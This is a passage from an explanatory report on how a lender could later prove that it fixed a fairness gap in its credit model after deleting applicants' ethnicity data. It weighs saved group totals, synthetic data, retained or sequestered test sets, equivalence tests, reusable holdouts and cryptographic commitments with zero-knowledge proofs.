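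Estimates from fewer records spread out more but were still centred on the right value, so the 68% does not mean that the other 32% of audits reached the wrong verdict. A wrong verdict is most likely when the true gap is small. For a seven-point gap in the parole data, over 10% of 1,000-record samples and a quarter of 500-record samples pointed to the wrong group. If our lender kept 30% of its file, the margin of error would rise from 3 points to 5.5 for the old model's gap and from 2.6 to 4.7 for the new one's. The two ranges would then overlap, and a risk officer could reasonably question whether the gap had shrunk at all.

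Missing columns affect an audit differently, because a model that lacks an input may make different decisions. The parole model relied on a few strong inputs, and the auditor could lose five to seven of the weakest before the results became unreliable. The insurance model relied more evenly on its inputs, and the auditor could lose only two or three. When the true gap was large, missing columns biased the estimate towards zero. The auditor avoids these problems if the file already contains the model's decisions, because there is then no need to run the model. A lender that removes columns from a test file should therefore store both models' decisions in it first.

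The researchers also deleted values from the five most important columns, but only for the disadvantaged group, whose records are often less complete in practice. Small gaps then looked bigger than they were, and large gaps looked somewhat smaller. Both errors would make an honest lender's repair look smaller than it was, because the audit would underestimate the large gap before the repair and overestimate the small gap after it.

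Auditors who had to train a replica did about as well as those with the original model when both had the same number of records to test on. But training the replica uses up most of the data. For the parole model, the researchers estimated that the auditor would need about 160% more records than the full audit set to get 90% of estimates inside the interval. They also assumed that the auditor knew the type of model and its settings, which a successor could learn only from good documentation.

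*Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (2025), a plain-language summary by the same researchers, advises auditors to take a worrying gap seriously even when the data are poor, but to place less trust in a finding of no gap, because incomplete data tend to hide disparities.

### Synthetic copies

Synthetic data may solve the lender's problem. A program learns the patterns in the 4,000 real applications and generates 4,000 invented ones. The lender then deletes the originals, and a successor can run any model on the synthetic set. Zaccour and colleagues tested four such generators, using each to produce 100 synthetic audit sets per dataset.

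A Gaussian copula models each column separately, then models how the columns vary together. CTGAN trains two neural networks against each other, one to generate records and the other to distinguish them from real ones. CopulaGAN combines the two approaches. PrivBayes estimates which columns depend on which, adds noise for differential privacy, and draws new records from the result.

All four did badly. For the large gaps, none produced estimates inside the full audit's interval, and the synthetic data understated the gap whenever there was one. The first three at least gave different results for models with small and large gaps, but PrivBayes showed near-equality every time. Its one good score, with over 80% of estimates inside the interval, was on a measure of the parole model with its original small gap. That score is probably weak evidence of the data's quality, since a method that always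 shows near-equality will be right whenever the groups are treated almost equally.

For checking whether a fix worked, this is worse than having no data. Suppose the lender keeps a PrivBayes copy and deletes the original file. Four years later the risk officer runs the new model on the copy and finds almost no gap, which seems to confirm the repair. The officer will discover the problem only by also running the old model, if it was kept, and finding that it looks fair too.

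This is partly because generators copy some groups better than others. Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, tested several generators on about 490,000 US census records, in which white people outnumbered Black people by about ten to one. Every generator reproduced Black people's records less faithfully than white people's. At a privacy budget of 1, one of the best generators had an error of about 3% for white men and 9% for Black men in the relationships between pairs of columns.

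They give two reasons. The first is that a generator has fewer examples of a small group to learn from, and privacy noise of a given size distorts that group's statistics more. The second is that a group's patterns may be too complicated for the generator, which then learns a structure that suits the majority. In experiments with artificial data, the second problem appeared even when the groups were the same size. Fitting a separate generator to each group usually reduced the difference but didn't remove it. The lender's minority group is a fifth of its test set, so at least the first problem would affect it.

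### The case for synthetic data

Yuan and Wang (2025) reach the opposite conclusion in *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data*. They propose that the auditor make a synthetic copy as soon as the real data arrive, discard the originals, and use the copy for all later audits, which is almost exactly what the lender wants to do. They tested this on three public datasets with a privacy budget of 1 and concluded that synthetic data generally preserve fairness properties "with a reasonable degree of accuracy".

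The study's own results don't support this very well. On a dataset of incomes from the 1994 US census, the gap between the rates at which one model predicted high incomes for men and women fell from 19.3 percentage points to 1.1 on the synthetic data. For another model, it fell from 17.2 points to 0.5. Yuan and Wang base their conclusion on the average difference across six measures, which stayed below 0.1 in every test. But 0.1 is ten percentage points, which is larger than the lender's entire eight-point flaw. Several of the measures were also close to zero to begin with, which kept the average down. On a dataset of criminal defendants, some gaps grew, so the errors don't consistently go in one direction.

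*P2NIA* (Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite et al., 2025) makes the more convincing case for synthetic data. In its scheme, a company labels its data with its model's predictions, makes a synthetic copy, and gives the copy to an auditor. The paper reports good estimates of three measures of bias with two generators, MST and AIM, that let the user choose which relationships to preserve. Both were set to preserve the joint counts of group, true outcome and prediction, which make up each group's confusion matrix. The synthetic dataset therefore works because it retains these group totals.

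That success has limits for the lender. The main tests used a privacy budget of 10, and accuracy fell with stricter budgets. The preserved counts also apply only to the model that made the predictions. If the risk officer ran a different model on the invented applicants, the result would depend on relationships the generator had only partly preserved, and the guarantee would no longer hold. Yuan and Wang likewise found that their results improved when they set the generator to keep the link between sex and outcome. A generator therefore seems able to preserve a gap if someone specifies which gap matters, but a lender that knows this can save the table instead.

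Some researchers are more hopeful. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) cites work in which synthetic test data allowed finer-grained checks than a small real test set, and evidence that generators built on tables of counts preserve relationships in the data better than deep learning does. This is consistent with the good results from MST and AIM. In medical imaging, *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) reports that a disease classifier ranked synthetic scans almost exactly as well as real ones, but scores that depend on the classifier's cutoff between healthy and ill drifted by 1.8 to 3.5 points. Loan refusals also depend on a cutoff, and if the drift differed between ethnic groups, that difference could easily exceed the one-point gap the lender wants to prove.

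A lender that still wants a synthetic copy could test it while the real file exists. *AuditLock* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) describes a strict way to do this. The holder of the data fixes the intended use, the subgroups and the acceptable error before comparing the copy with protected real records. Generators based on machine learning passed in one of 18 attempts in the first round and none of 12 in the second. A failure meant that the test could not confirm the copy was close enough, not that it had shown the copy was bad. The test also concerned models trained on synthetic data, whereas the lender would use its copy to test a model. The lender could still apply the principle by running both its models on the real and the synthetic applicants and saving the four gaps, one for each model on each dataset, though it would then have saved the real totals too.

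### Questions nobody asked at the time

The evidence favours saving group totals, with a little noise added if the lender plans to publish them or release many tables. If the lender recorded the totals honestly, they support the claims that the flaw existed and that the change removed it, but they can't show how the model behaves today.

The main weakness of these tables is that somebody has to choose them in advance. The risk officer can't tell from a table split only by ethnicity whether the new model is fair to minority women. The lender's half-matrices also can't show how often the old model approved people who would not have repaid, which the officer might want to know if the lender closed the gap by taking on bad loans. The lender could avoid some of this by saving full matrices, splitting them by sex and age as well, and repeating them for several refusal thresholds. But each extra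 split makes the groups smaller, and each extra noisy table uses more of the privacy budget.

A simple addition would be to record how many people received each combination of old and new decisions. The totals show that wrongful refusals fell from 160 to 104, but not how many of the 800 people got a different answer. Suppose the new model approved 70 of the 160 and refused 14 whom the old one had approved. The margin of error on the improvement of 56 would then be about 18. An auditor who had only the two totals would have to treat them as if they came from separate samples, which would give a margin of about 29.

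Unexpected results are also hard to explain from totals alone. LinkedIn measures whether its recommendations work equally well for different ethnic groups in the United States, and deletes all data about individual members after each measurement. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes one test that found no significant differences between groups, but in which every group scored below 80% of the figure for the system's full test data. The researchers think the most likely cause is that the test had to leave out members in certain places. A later auditor with only the group results could not check that explanation. For the same reason, Zaccour and colleagues want organisations to publish totals as a minimum, in addition to giving auditors access to individual records.

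The simulations also assume that whoever supplies the totals is honest. Our lender could have counted 140 wrongful refusals among minority applicants after the repair and written down 104. If the lender kept the old test set without the ethnicity column, the officer can partly check the totals by running the new model on all 4,000 applicants, which should give 488 wrongful refusals, the sum of 384 and 104. But a lender could lower the minority count and raise the majority count by the same amount, leaving the sum unchanged. To detect that, the officer would need evidence that ties the totals to the original file, such as a cryptographic proof made before the deletion.

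## Retained test sets and new measurements

The risk officer can also check the lender's totals by measuring again. If the lender kept its test set, the officer can run models on the original 4,000 applicants. If it kept the old and new models instead, the officer can run both on later applicants.

### Old applicants or new ones

The officer could recount the 160 and the 104 only with the original test set, and a recount by ethnic group would also need the deleted ethnicity column. Keeping the whole set is therefore mainly an option for developers whose test data contain nothing as sensitive as ethnicity, or who, like employers in California, are allowed by law to keep it.

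New data avoid this problem because the lender can collect ethnicity again, take the measurement, and then delete the ethnicity data. The officer's findings depend on which models still exist.

| What the officer has | The flaw existed | The change removed it | It is still absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old test set with ethnicity, both models | Yes, by recount | Yes, for those applicants | Only if the applicants haven't changed |
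| Fresh data, both models | Partly: shows how the old model treats today's applicants | Yes, for today's applicants | Yes |
| Fresh data, today's model only | No | No | Yes |

The table covers the case where the repaired model is still in use. If the lender has since replaced it, the officer has to test the replacement as well.

The bottom row is the cheapest option, and it is easy to read too much into it. Suppose the officer tests only today's model and finds error rates of 12% and 13%. It is tempting to subtract this one-point gap from the original eight and credit the fix with the other seven. But in four years the lender may have opened branches in richer districts or dropped a risky type of loan, and either could have narrowed the gap without any repair. Running the old model on the new applicants separates these causes:

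8 − 1 = (8 − old model's gap today) + (old model's gap today − 1)

The first bracket is the part due to the change in applicants, and the second is the part due to the change in the model. If the old model would wrongly refuse 20% of today's minority applicants and 12% of the majority, its gap is still eight points, and the fix accounts for all seven points of the reduction. If it would refuse 14% and 12%, its gap is now two points, so the fix accounts for one point and the change in applicants for six. Without the old model, the officer can measure only the total reduction and can't divide it between the two causes.

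Keeping the model file may not be enough to make this comparison. The old model needs its inputs in the form it was built for, so the lender must also keep the code that prepares them. Even then, the comparison could be meaningless if a credit bureau has changed its scoring scale.

The lender also has no repayment records for the applicants it refused. If the officer tests both models on customers whom the new model approved and who then repaid, the new model will have no wrongful refusals, because it approved everyone in the sample. To measure its wrongful refusals fairly, the lender would have to approve a random selection of the applicants the model rejects, or find out whether rejected applicants repaid loans elsewhere. Random approvals cost money, and it may take a year or more to see who defaults.

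### Showing that a gap is small enough

The margin of error on a gap between two groups, at 95% confidence, is

1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

where p₁ and n₁ are the minority's error rate and number of applicants, and p₂ and n₂ are the majority's. This formula gives the margins of 3.0 points for the lender's old model and 2.6 for its new one. The resulting ranges, 5.0 to 11.0 points and −1.6 to 3.6, don't overlap, so the data show an improvement.

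Suppose the lender has promised to bring the gap below two points. Its data don't show that it has, because they are also consistent with a gap of three points. The lender may be inclined to report that it "found no significant difference" between the groups, which would be true. The usual statistical test assumes that both groups have the same error rate and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. It declares a difference only if the gap is at least 1.96 standard errors, and the new model's gap is 0.76 standard errors (the standard error is the margin divided by 1.96).

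A small sample seldom provides strong evidence against a claim. If the lender had left the old model unchanged, tested it on 80 minority and 320 majority applicants, and again found rates of 20% and 12%, the gap would be 1.66 standard errors. The lender could then report no significant difference, even though the model still had its full eight-point flaw.

A test for "small enough" reverses the burden of proof. It assumes that the gap is at least two points until the data contradict this, and the lender passes only if

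gap + 1.645 × standard error < 2 points

The multiplier is 1.645 because the test checks for a gap in only one direction, and it gives a model with a true gap of two points a 5% chance of passing by luck. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test, and one that guards against a gap in either direction an equivalence test. The new model scores 1 + 1.645 × 1.32, or 3.2 points, and fails. The unrepaired model on the tiny sample scores about 16 and also fails. Under this test, a small sample makes it harder for the lender to pass rather than easier.

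To plan a test that a good model would probably pass, the lender needs this many minority applicants:

n₁ = (1.645 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)/k ] / (limit − true gap)²

Here k is the number of majority applicants for each minority applicant, and 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80%, so the model would pass four times in five. With error rates of 13% and 12% (a true gap of one point), a limit of two points and k = 4, the required sample is about 8,600 minority and 34,500 majority applicants, nearly eleven times the size of the lender's test set.

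The number needed depends heavily on how close the true gap is to the limit. If the fix had removed the gap completely, about 2,000 minority applicants would be enough, but with a true gap of 1.5 points the lender would need about 35,000. Sampling equal numbers from each group would reduce the total from 43,000 to 27,000, but it would require 13,500 minority applicants, and a small lender may not have that many.

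Few lenders are likely to collect ethnicity data on this scale. Our lender's data still support the narrower claim that the gap fell by about seven points and is now probably below 3.2.

### Running both models on the same people

The improvement itself takes far fewer people to confirm, provided that both models judge the same applicants. Let b be the number of minority applicants whom only the old model wrongly refused, and c the number whom only the new one did. The improvement is (b − c)/n, and its margin of error is

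1.96 × √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

In the earlier example, b was 70, c was 14 and n was 800, so the minority's error rate fell by 7 percentage points, plus or minus 2.2. The margin is smaller than it would be with two separate samples because 716 of the 800 applicants got the same answer from both models, so chance differences in who was sampled largely cancel out.

If the two models disagree as often on new applicants as before, the officer would need fewer than 200 minority applicants for an 80% chance of confirming a seven-point fall. An officer who has the old model can therefore check the repair with a modest amount of new ethnicity data.

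Pairing doesn't help with the remaining gap because that gap is between minority and majority applicants, who are different people whichever model evaluates them. The lender would still need its 8,600.

### A fix confirmed on a kept benchmark

The Gender Shades study is an example of outsiders confirming a repair on a retained test set. In May 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They used the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of photographs of members of parliament labelled by gender and skin type. The programs were right about 99% of the time for lighter-skinned men, but WGBH's *Addressing Gender and Racial Bias in Facial Recognition Technology* (2018) gives error rates for darker-skinned women of close to 35% for IBM, 34.5% for Face++ and 20.8% for Microsoft.

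The researchers sent the companies their results in December 2017 and published them in February 2018. All three companies released new versions. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini tested the new versions on the same photographs for *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same group, 2018 | Gap between worst and best group, 2017 | Same gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
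| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |

Because the photographs and labels stayed the same, the fall in errors must come from the new software. The re-audit supports the claims that the flaw existed, that the companies changed their models and that the change reduced the flaw, though at IBM half the gap remained. It provides less evidence of how the companies reduced the flaw. They credited more varied training data, but outsiders could not check this.

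The scoring rule mattered as much as the photographs. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own replica of the test, a fifth of the rate found in the re-audit. IBM counted only answers its program gave with at least 99% confidence, whereas the researchers counted every answer. Developers that keep a test set should also keep its scoring rule.

The re-audit also covered two companies that the first study had left out. Amazon's program misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%. These error rates suggest that public criticism had pushed the three companies in the first study to improve, but nobody measured Amazon's and Kairos's programs in 2017, so nobody knows how much they had changed by the re-audit.

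A repair to one task also does not carry over to another. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition, which decides whether two photographs show the same person. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) ran 189 recognition algorithms on 18.27 million photographs and found that false match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. They also complained that people widely cited studies of gender classification as evidence about recognition, which works differently.

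### How reuse wears out a test set

The researchers did not share the benchmark with the companies or the public between the two audits, so the companies could not tune their programs to those exact photographs. But the companies could have built a similar set from the published description, and Raji and Buolamwini accept that the new versions may do better on this benchmark than on other faces.

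Our lender had access to its test set and could tune the model to it without meaning to. Suppose it tried ten versions of the model, each of which would wrongly refuse 15% of minority applicants in the long run. On a sample of 800, chance moves each score by about 1.3 points. If the versions made unrelated mistakes, the best of the ten would score about 13% on average, and the lender would report a two-point improvement that didn't happen. Real versions share many of their mistakes, so the effect would usually be smaller.

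Statisticians can correct for this if the lender fixed the list of versions in advance, but it is harder if the engineers looked at each score before deciding what to try next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated the danger in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, using data that contained no real pattern. They generated 20,000 records with 10,000 random attributes each, gave every record a random label, and set half the records aside as a holdout, or test set. A simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, and built a classifier from the 500 strongest. The classifier was over 63% accurate on the holdout but only 50% accurate on fresh data, no better than guessing. The analyst had used the holdout only to check which attributes to keep, but this still made the holdout score unreliable.

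### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues propose that developers should not see the holdout at all. They send their questions to a program called Thresholdout, which works as follows:

1. The developer asks for an average, such as a model's error rate.
2. Thresholdout calculates it on both the training data and the holdout.
3. If the two figures differ by less than a set threshold, with a little random noise added to the threshold, it returns the training figure. The developer learns only that the two roughly agree.
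4. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout figure with noise added and deducts one from a budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The noise comes from differential privacy, the technique the lender could use to protect its published totals. Because the noisy answers reveal little about any one person's record, they also make it harder for the developer to tune a model to the test set.

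Thresholdout has a mathematical guarantee that, with high probability, every answer it gives before the budget runs out is within a chosen tolerance τ of the true population value. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number that use up budget grows more slowly than the square of that size.

This guarantee is of little practical use to a lender with 4,000 applicants. If the lender wants to ask 100 questions, allow ten deductions, and have all the answers be within one point with 95% confidence, the constants in the proof require about 1.4 billion holdout records. Dwork and colleagues did not intend those constants for direct use, and their own experiment used looser settings and 10,000 records. But the experiment's threshold was four points, so an answer could be wrong by up to four points, and the lender is trying to establish a gap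 of one.

The guarantee also covers only the population the holdout came from, so it can't protect the lender if its applicants change. And it fails if the engineers can open the file directly, so someone else has to control access.

A second method in the same paper suits an auditor better, because the custodian of the test set tells the developer only whether a model passed the two-point test. The custodian closes the test after the first pass, so until then the developer has heard only "fail", which gives them almost nothing to tune to. If the custodian allows three attempts, they can keep the overall chance of a lucky pass at 5% by allowing each attempt a third of that chance. This stricter standard raises the number of minority applicants needed from 8,600 to about 12,300.

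Later work is partly reassuring. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a way to test a wider range of hypotheses than Thresholdout can, without a special analysis for each kind. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, collected new test images for ImageNet, a collection that researchers had reused for years, to check how much damage the reuse had done. Models scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new images, but those that did better on the old set generally did better on the new one too. The researchers attributed the drop to the new images being slightly harder, not to tuning on the old ones. Reuse may therefore distort a comparison between two models less than it distorts either model's own score. But ImageNet's test set is much larger than the lender's, and a small set is easier to overfit.

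### Old labels and changed populations

A test set can also become less useful even if nobody changes it. In 2014 and 2024, NIST tested age-estimation software on the same set of visa photographs, taken at US consulates in Mexico. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best algorithm's average error on this set fell from 4.3 years to 3.1. As with Gender Shades, the photographs stayed the same, so the software must have improved.

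The old set is a poorer guide to how the software performs elsewhere. For people aged 18 to 24, an algorithm from the company Incode was wrong by 3.5 years on average on the visa photographs and by 4.5 on photographs taken at border crossings. Testing on the lender's 4,000 applicants could still show in four years that the new model is fairer than the old one, but it might show little about people who by then apply by phone for a new type of loan.

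Labels can be wrong from the start, and correcting them changes the measured error rate. In 2019 NIST introduced a set of police photographs with more reliable records of who was in each picture. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) gives substantially lower rates of missed matches on this set than earlier reports did. Some of the errors that NIST had attributed to the software were presumably errors in the records. A developer that tested the same software first with the old labels and then with the new ones would seem to have improved it.

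Label errors could easily reverse the lender's one-point gap. Suppose 40 of the 800 minority applicants the lender judged creditworthy would have defaulted, and both models refused all 40. The new model then wrongly refused 64 of the other 760, or 8.4%, well below the majority's 12%. The old model wrongly refused 120 of the 760, or 15.8%. The improvement grows only from 7.0 points to 7.4, but the remaining gap now favors minority applicants. An auditor should generally trust a measured improvement more than a measured remaining gap.

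### Who could hold the test set

NIST's tests show how an outside custodian can work. For its 2006 test, NIST used what it calls sequestered data, which researchers and developers had not seen before. Developers send NIST their finished software, and NIST runs it on photographs that they never receive. Under the rules in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), the software may not adapt to the test data or contact any server. If NIST catches the software trying to make a connection, NIST stops all tests for that developer and deletes its reports. Before the full test, NIST checks that the software gives the same outputs on NIST's computers as on the developer's.

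A developer may submit new software to NIST's face recognition tests only once every four months, partly to limit how fast the developer can tune it to the test data. *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), a NIST web page last updated in April 2025, still lists this limit. The tests continue, and *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that differences between demographic groups remain.

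NIST's testing has two weaknesses as a way to audit fixes. First, NIST runs only each developer's two most recent algorithms on all its current tests and doesn't normally run older ones on new data. It therefore loses the comparison between the unrepaired and repaired versions when it acquires new photographs. Second, the algorithms are prototypes, which may differ from the products customers use. Grother and colleagues advise the owner of a system to measure its own algorithm on its own images.

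In Europe, a custodian must also work within the rule that the lender may not give other parties access to its ethnicity data. NIST's method meets this rule only in part. Developers send their models to NIST and never see the photographs, but NIST got the photographs from other US agencies, which had collected them for immigration, travel and law enforcement. A European custodian would likewise need data that somebody had collected on another legal basis, because the lender could not share its own test file.

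The lender could hold the set without breaking that rule, but this would conflict with its duty to delete. Its engineers could also test on the set as often as they liked. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) adds that outsiders don't regard internal audits as credible or independent, partly because companies rarely publish the results.

A regulator might copy the ethnicity file during an inspection, but it would need its own legal ground to keep the copy, and storage limitation applies to regulators too. It could more easily hold one general test set for all lenders, as NIST does for face recognition developers. The regulator could use that set to test whether a model is fair today, but not to check whether the lender had counted correctly four years ago.

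A national statistics office may already hold ethnicity data, though not every European country collects it. The lender could send the office the applications and both models' decisions without any ethnicity column, and the office could match them to its own records and return only group totals. The lender would still need a legal basis for sending this data, and statistical confidentiality laws may forbid the office from helping to check a particular company.

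An independent body, such as a university or a testing laboratory, could not receive the lender's file either, but it could recruit volunteers willing to state their ethnicity and share their credit history. Volunteers may differ from ordinary applicants. Finding 8,600 from a minority would also be slow, so it is more realistic to confirm the improvement with a few hundred.

An auditor may not need to hold any data. *Near-Optimal Procedures for Model Discrimination with Non-Disclosure Properties* (Ostrovskii, Ndaoud and colleagues, 2020) describes a protocol that could be used, for example, to check whether a platform has really removed deleted records from its model. The auditor chooses the size of two samples, one representing the data with the deleted records and one representing the data without them. The platform calculates how well its model fits each sample and sends back the two scores.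 The auditor then picks the better fit without seeing the model or the samples. An auditor could likewise set the sample size and pass mark for a test run by the lender's own staff, but would have to trust the lender's calculations.

The statistics office and the independent body seem the best candidates, because neither needs the lender's ethnicity file. Whichever it chose, the lender would do well to deposit both models there when it made the fix. The custodian could then run them immediately, while the lender's figures could still be questioned, and again whenever a successor asked.

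### Privacy objections

The duty to delete is meant to remove the risk that a custodian creates by keeping sensitive data for years. Biometric Update's *Researchers say NIST biometric datasets include images of vulnerable individuals* describes complaints that NIST uses photographs of people who never consented. One set contains police photographs taken before trial and pictures of people who have since died. Almost half of the photographs in that set show Black people. Another set comes from a programme to investigate child sexual abuse images.

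NIST replied that it uses other agencies' data "in accordance with Human Subject Protection review and applicable regulations". It also refuses to give developers the abuse images and warns them that possessing such material is usually illegal. Sequestering the photographs keeps them in one place, which protects the people in them as well as the test. But NIST's reply is about whether it followed the rules, and doesn't address the critics' objection that nobody asked the people photographed. Secrecy makes that harder to fix, because people can't object to the use of a photograph they don't know NIST has.

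Fixing a flaw can raise the same objection. To address the weaknesses that Gender Shades had found, IBM built a large collection of images called Diversity in Faces. It took the images from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where the photographers had allowed re-use but nobody had asked the people in the pictures.

The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark is easier to defend, since members of parliament are public figures whose official portraits are already published. Loan applicants are private individuals, so a lasting test set of their data would probably depend on consent, which they can withdraw. If 50 of 800 volunteers left, the custodian could no longer reproduce its earlier totals exactly. It could still run both the old and new models on the remaining 750, which is another reason to keep the old model.

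## Cryptographic commitments and proofs made before deletion

Even without a custodian, the lender can make its figures more credible while the ethnicity data still exist. It can seal the test file cryptographically, prove what its two models did on the sealed file, and then destroy the contents. A lender that counted 140 wrongful refusals could not use the true file to prove that there were 104. The method's main weakness is that the lender could seal a false file instead.

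### Sealing a file of four applicants

The basic tool is a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short number, typically 256 bits long. Changing a single letter of the file produces a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same number.

| Applicant | Group | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Minority | Refused | Approved |
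| Ben | Minority | Approved | Approved |
| Carla | Majority | Approved | Approved |
| David | Majority | Refused | Refused |

The lender could hash Ana's row and publish the result, but this would not protect her. Anyone with access to the lender's ordinary loan records already knows everything in the row except her ethnicity. They could hash the row once with "minority" and once with "majority" and see which result matches. The lender therefore adds a salt, a long random number that it keeps secret and never reuses:

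L(Ana) = hash(Ana's row, Ana's salt)

The result is a commitment to Ana's row. The row and the salt together are its opening. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) describes the two properties a commitment needs. It must be hiding, so that it reveals nothing about the contents, and binding, so that nobody can find different contents that fit it. Because the commitment is binding, the lender can't later produce a matching row that lists Ana as a majority applicant.

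A Merkle tree combines many commitments into one. The lender hashes the four commitments in pairs and then hashes the two results:

N₁ = hash(L(Ana), L(Ben))
N₂ = hash(L(Carla), L(David))
root = hash(N₁, N₂)

The lender needs to publish only the root. To show that Carla's row was in the file, it reveals her row and salt, along with L(David) and N₁. An auditor can then calculate L(Carla), N₂ and the root, and check that the root matches the published value, without learning anything about the other three people. The number of extra values grows slowly with the number of applicants. For 4,000 applicants, the lender would have to supply 12 of them, totaling less than half a kilobyte.

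### A seal that nobody can open

Suppose the lender publishes the root and then deletes the rows and salts. Four years later, the risk officer has a 256-bit number and a claim that the new model wrongly refused 104 of 800 minority applicants. The officer can't use the number to check the claim, because opening the commitment requires the deleted rows and salts.

The lender can't solve this by deleting the ethnicity column and keeping the salts. If it also kept the commitments to individual rows, the salts would be as sensitive as the column itself, because anyone who had them along with the commitments and loan records could try both ethnicities for each applicant and recover the whole column in at most 8,000 attempts.

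The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) reach the same conclusion from the privacy side. They concern blockchains, shared records that are very hard to alter, but their reasoning about hashes seems to apply wherever the lender publishes its root. The EDPB treats a salted hash of personal data as personal data. Once the organisation deletes the salt, nobody should be able to link the hash to the original data, provided that the salt was well chosen and never leaked and that nobody has broken the hash function. The guidelines call a "perfectly hiding" commitment "useless" once the organisation has deleted both the data and the witness (the secret random value, here the salt), because nobody can then recover or even recognise the original data.

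In a perfectly hiding scheme, every possible file has some witness that would make it fit the commitment. Once the real witness is gone, the commitment fits a file of invented applicants as well as it fits the true test file. The EDPB means this as reassurance that the commitment is safe to keep, but it also means the officer cannot use the commitment as evidence. The lender therefore has to prove whatever it wants to prove while it can still open the commitment.

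A lender that does so can't assume regulators will approve. After a public consultation, the EDPB added zero-knowledge proofs to the techniques that may reduce risks to people, if organisations test them carefully and take other suitable measures. It did not accept requests to recognise particular cryptographic methods as fully compliant.

### Proving the gap before deleting the data

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a program gave a certain result on hidden data and reveals nothing else about the data. The lender could use one as follows:

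1. It commits to the test file, the old model and the new model, and publishes the three commitments.
2. It publishes the program that will count wrongful refusals in each group.
3. It runs the program and gets 160 and 384 for the old model, and 104 and 384 for the new one.
4. It produces a proof that the program gives these counts on the committed file and models.
5. It publishes the counts and the proof with a timestamp from an outside body.
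6. It deletes the ethnicity data and every salt used for the test file. It keeps both models and the openings of their commitments.

For step 4, the lender has to rewrite the program as equations. Let b be 1 for a minority applicant and 0 for a majority applicant, and let r be 1 if the old model refused the applicant and 0 if it approved them. In the four-row file, the values of b are 1, 1, 0, 0 and those of r are 1, 0, 0, 1. The statement that the old model refused one of two minority applicants becomes:

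sum of b = 2
sum of b × r = 1
b × (1 − b) = 0 for each applicant

The last line restricts b to 0 or 1. Many more equations force r to equal the committed model's output and tie the applicants' data to the published root. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) counts outcomes this way, with a hidden running total for each group.

An auditor can't check the equations one by one without seeing the data. In simplified form, the auditor picks a random number x and checks a single sum: the error in the first equation times x, plus the error in the second times x², and so on. If every equation holds, the sum is zero. If any equation fails, the sum is a nonzero polynomial in x whose degree is at most the number of equations, so it is zero for at most that many values of x. *FAIRZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses numbers from a set of about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. With a million equations, a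 false statement would pass for fewer than one in ten trillion choices of x, and the system draws x from an even larger set to make this less likely. The lender has to commit to its hidden values before it learns x, so it can't adjust them to fit. Extra random values keep the sum from revealing anything about an applicant.

The proof depends on having the right equations. If the lender left out b × (1 − b) = 0, it could give some applicants a b of 3 or −2 and reach almost any total. Zhang and colleagues had to fix a similar flaw. Their system needs the largest of a set of numbers calculated from the model, and a dishonest provider could have submitted the same smaller number again and again, so they added a check that prevents this. The officer therefore needs the program as well as the proof, and someone competent to read the program.

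### What the officer can check afterwards

The officer can verify the proof four years later without the lender's help. It would show that the four counts are correct for the committed file and that the lender tested both models on the same applicants.

The two model commitments remain useful because the lender still has the models. The officer can ask the lender to open the commitments to check that the archived old model and the model now in use are the two in the proof. If they match, the officer can also run both models on new applicants, knowing that the lender has not substituted a worse "old" model to exaggerate the repair.

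Nobody can run a new calculation on the file after it is deleted. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which an auditor can ask for any function of the data and the model, and the provider returns the answer with a proof. But the provider needs the data to calculate the answer, so the auditor has to ask before the deletion. As with saved totals, the lender therefore has to choose its tables in advance and include every one it might need in the program at step 2.

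The proof also can't show how many files the lender tried. The lender could commit to ten test files, run both models on each, and publish only the most flattering result. If the lender had to log each commitment when making it, in an outside register that numbered the entries, an auditor could see that there were nine others.

### Who a proof can convince

The officer wasn't there when the lender made the proof, so the proof has to be transferable. Whether it is depends on who picks the random number x.

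An auditor who picks x during a live exchange knows that the lender couldn't have predicted it. The officer, reading a record of the exchange later, can't tell whether the auditor told the lender x in advance, so a live proof convinces only the auditor who took part. In a non-interactive proof, the lender calculates x by hashing its own commitments and the statement it wants to prove, so nobody chooses x and anyone can repeat the calculation.

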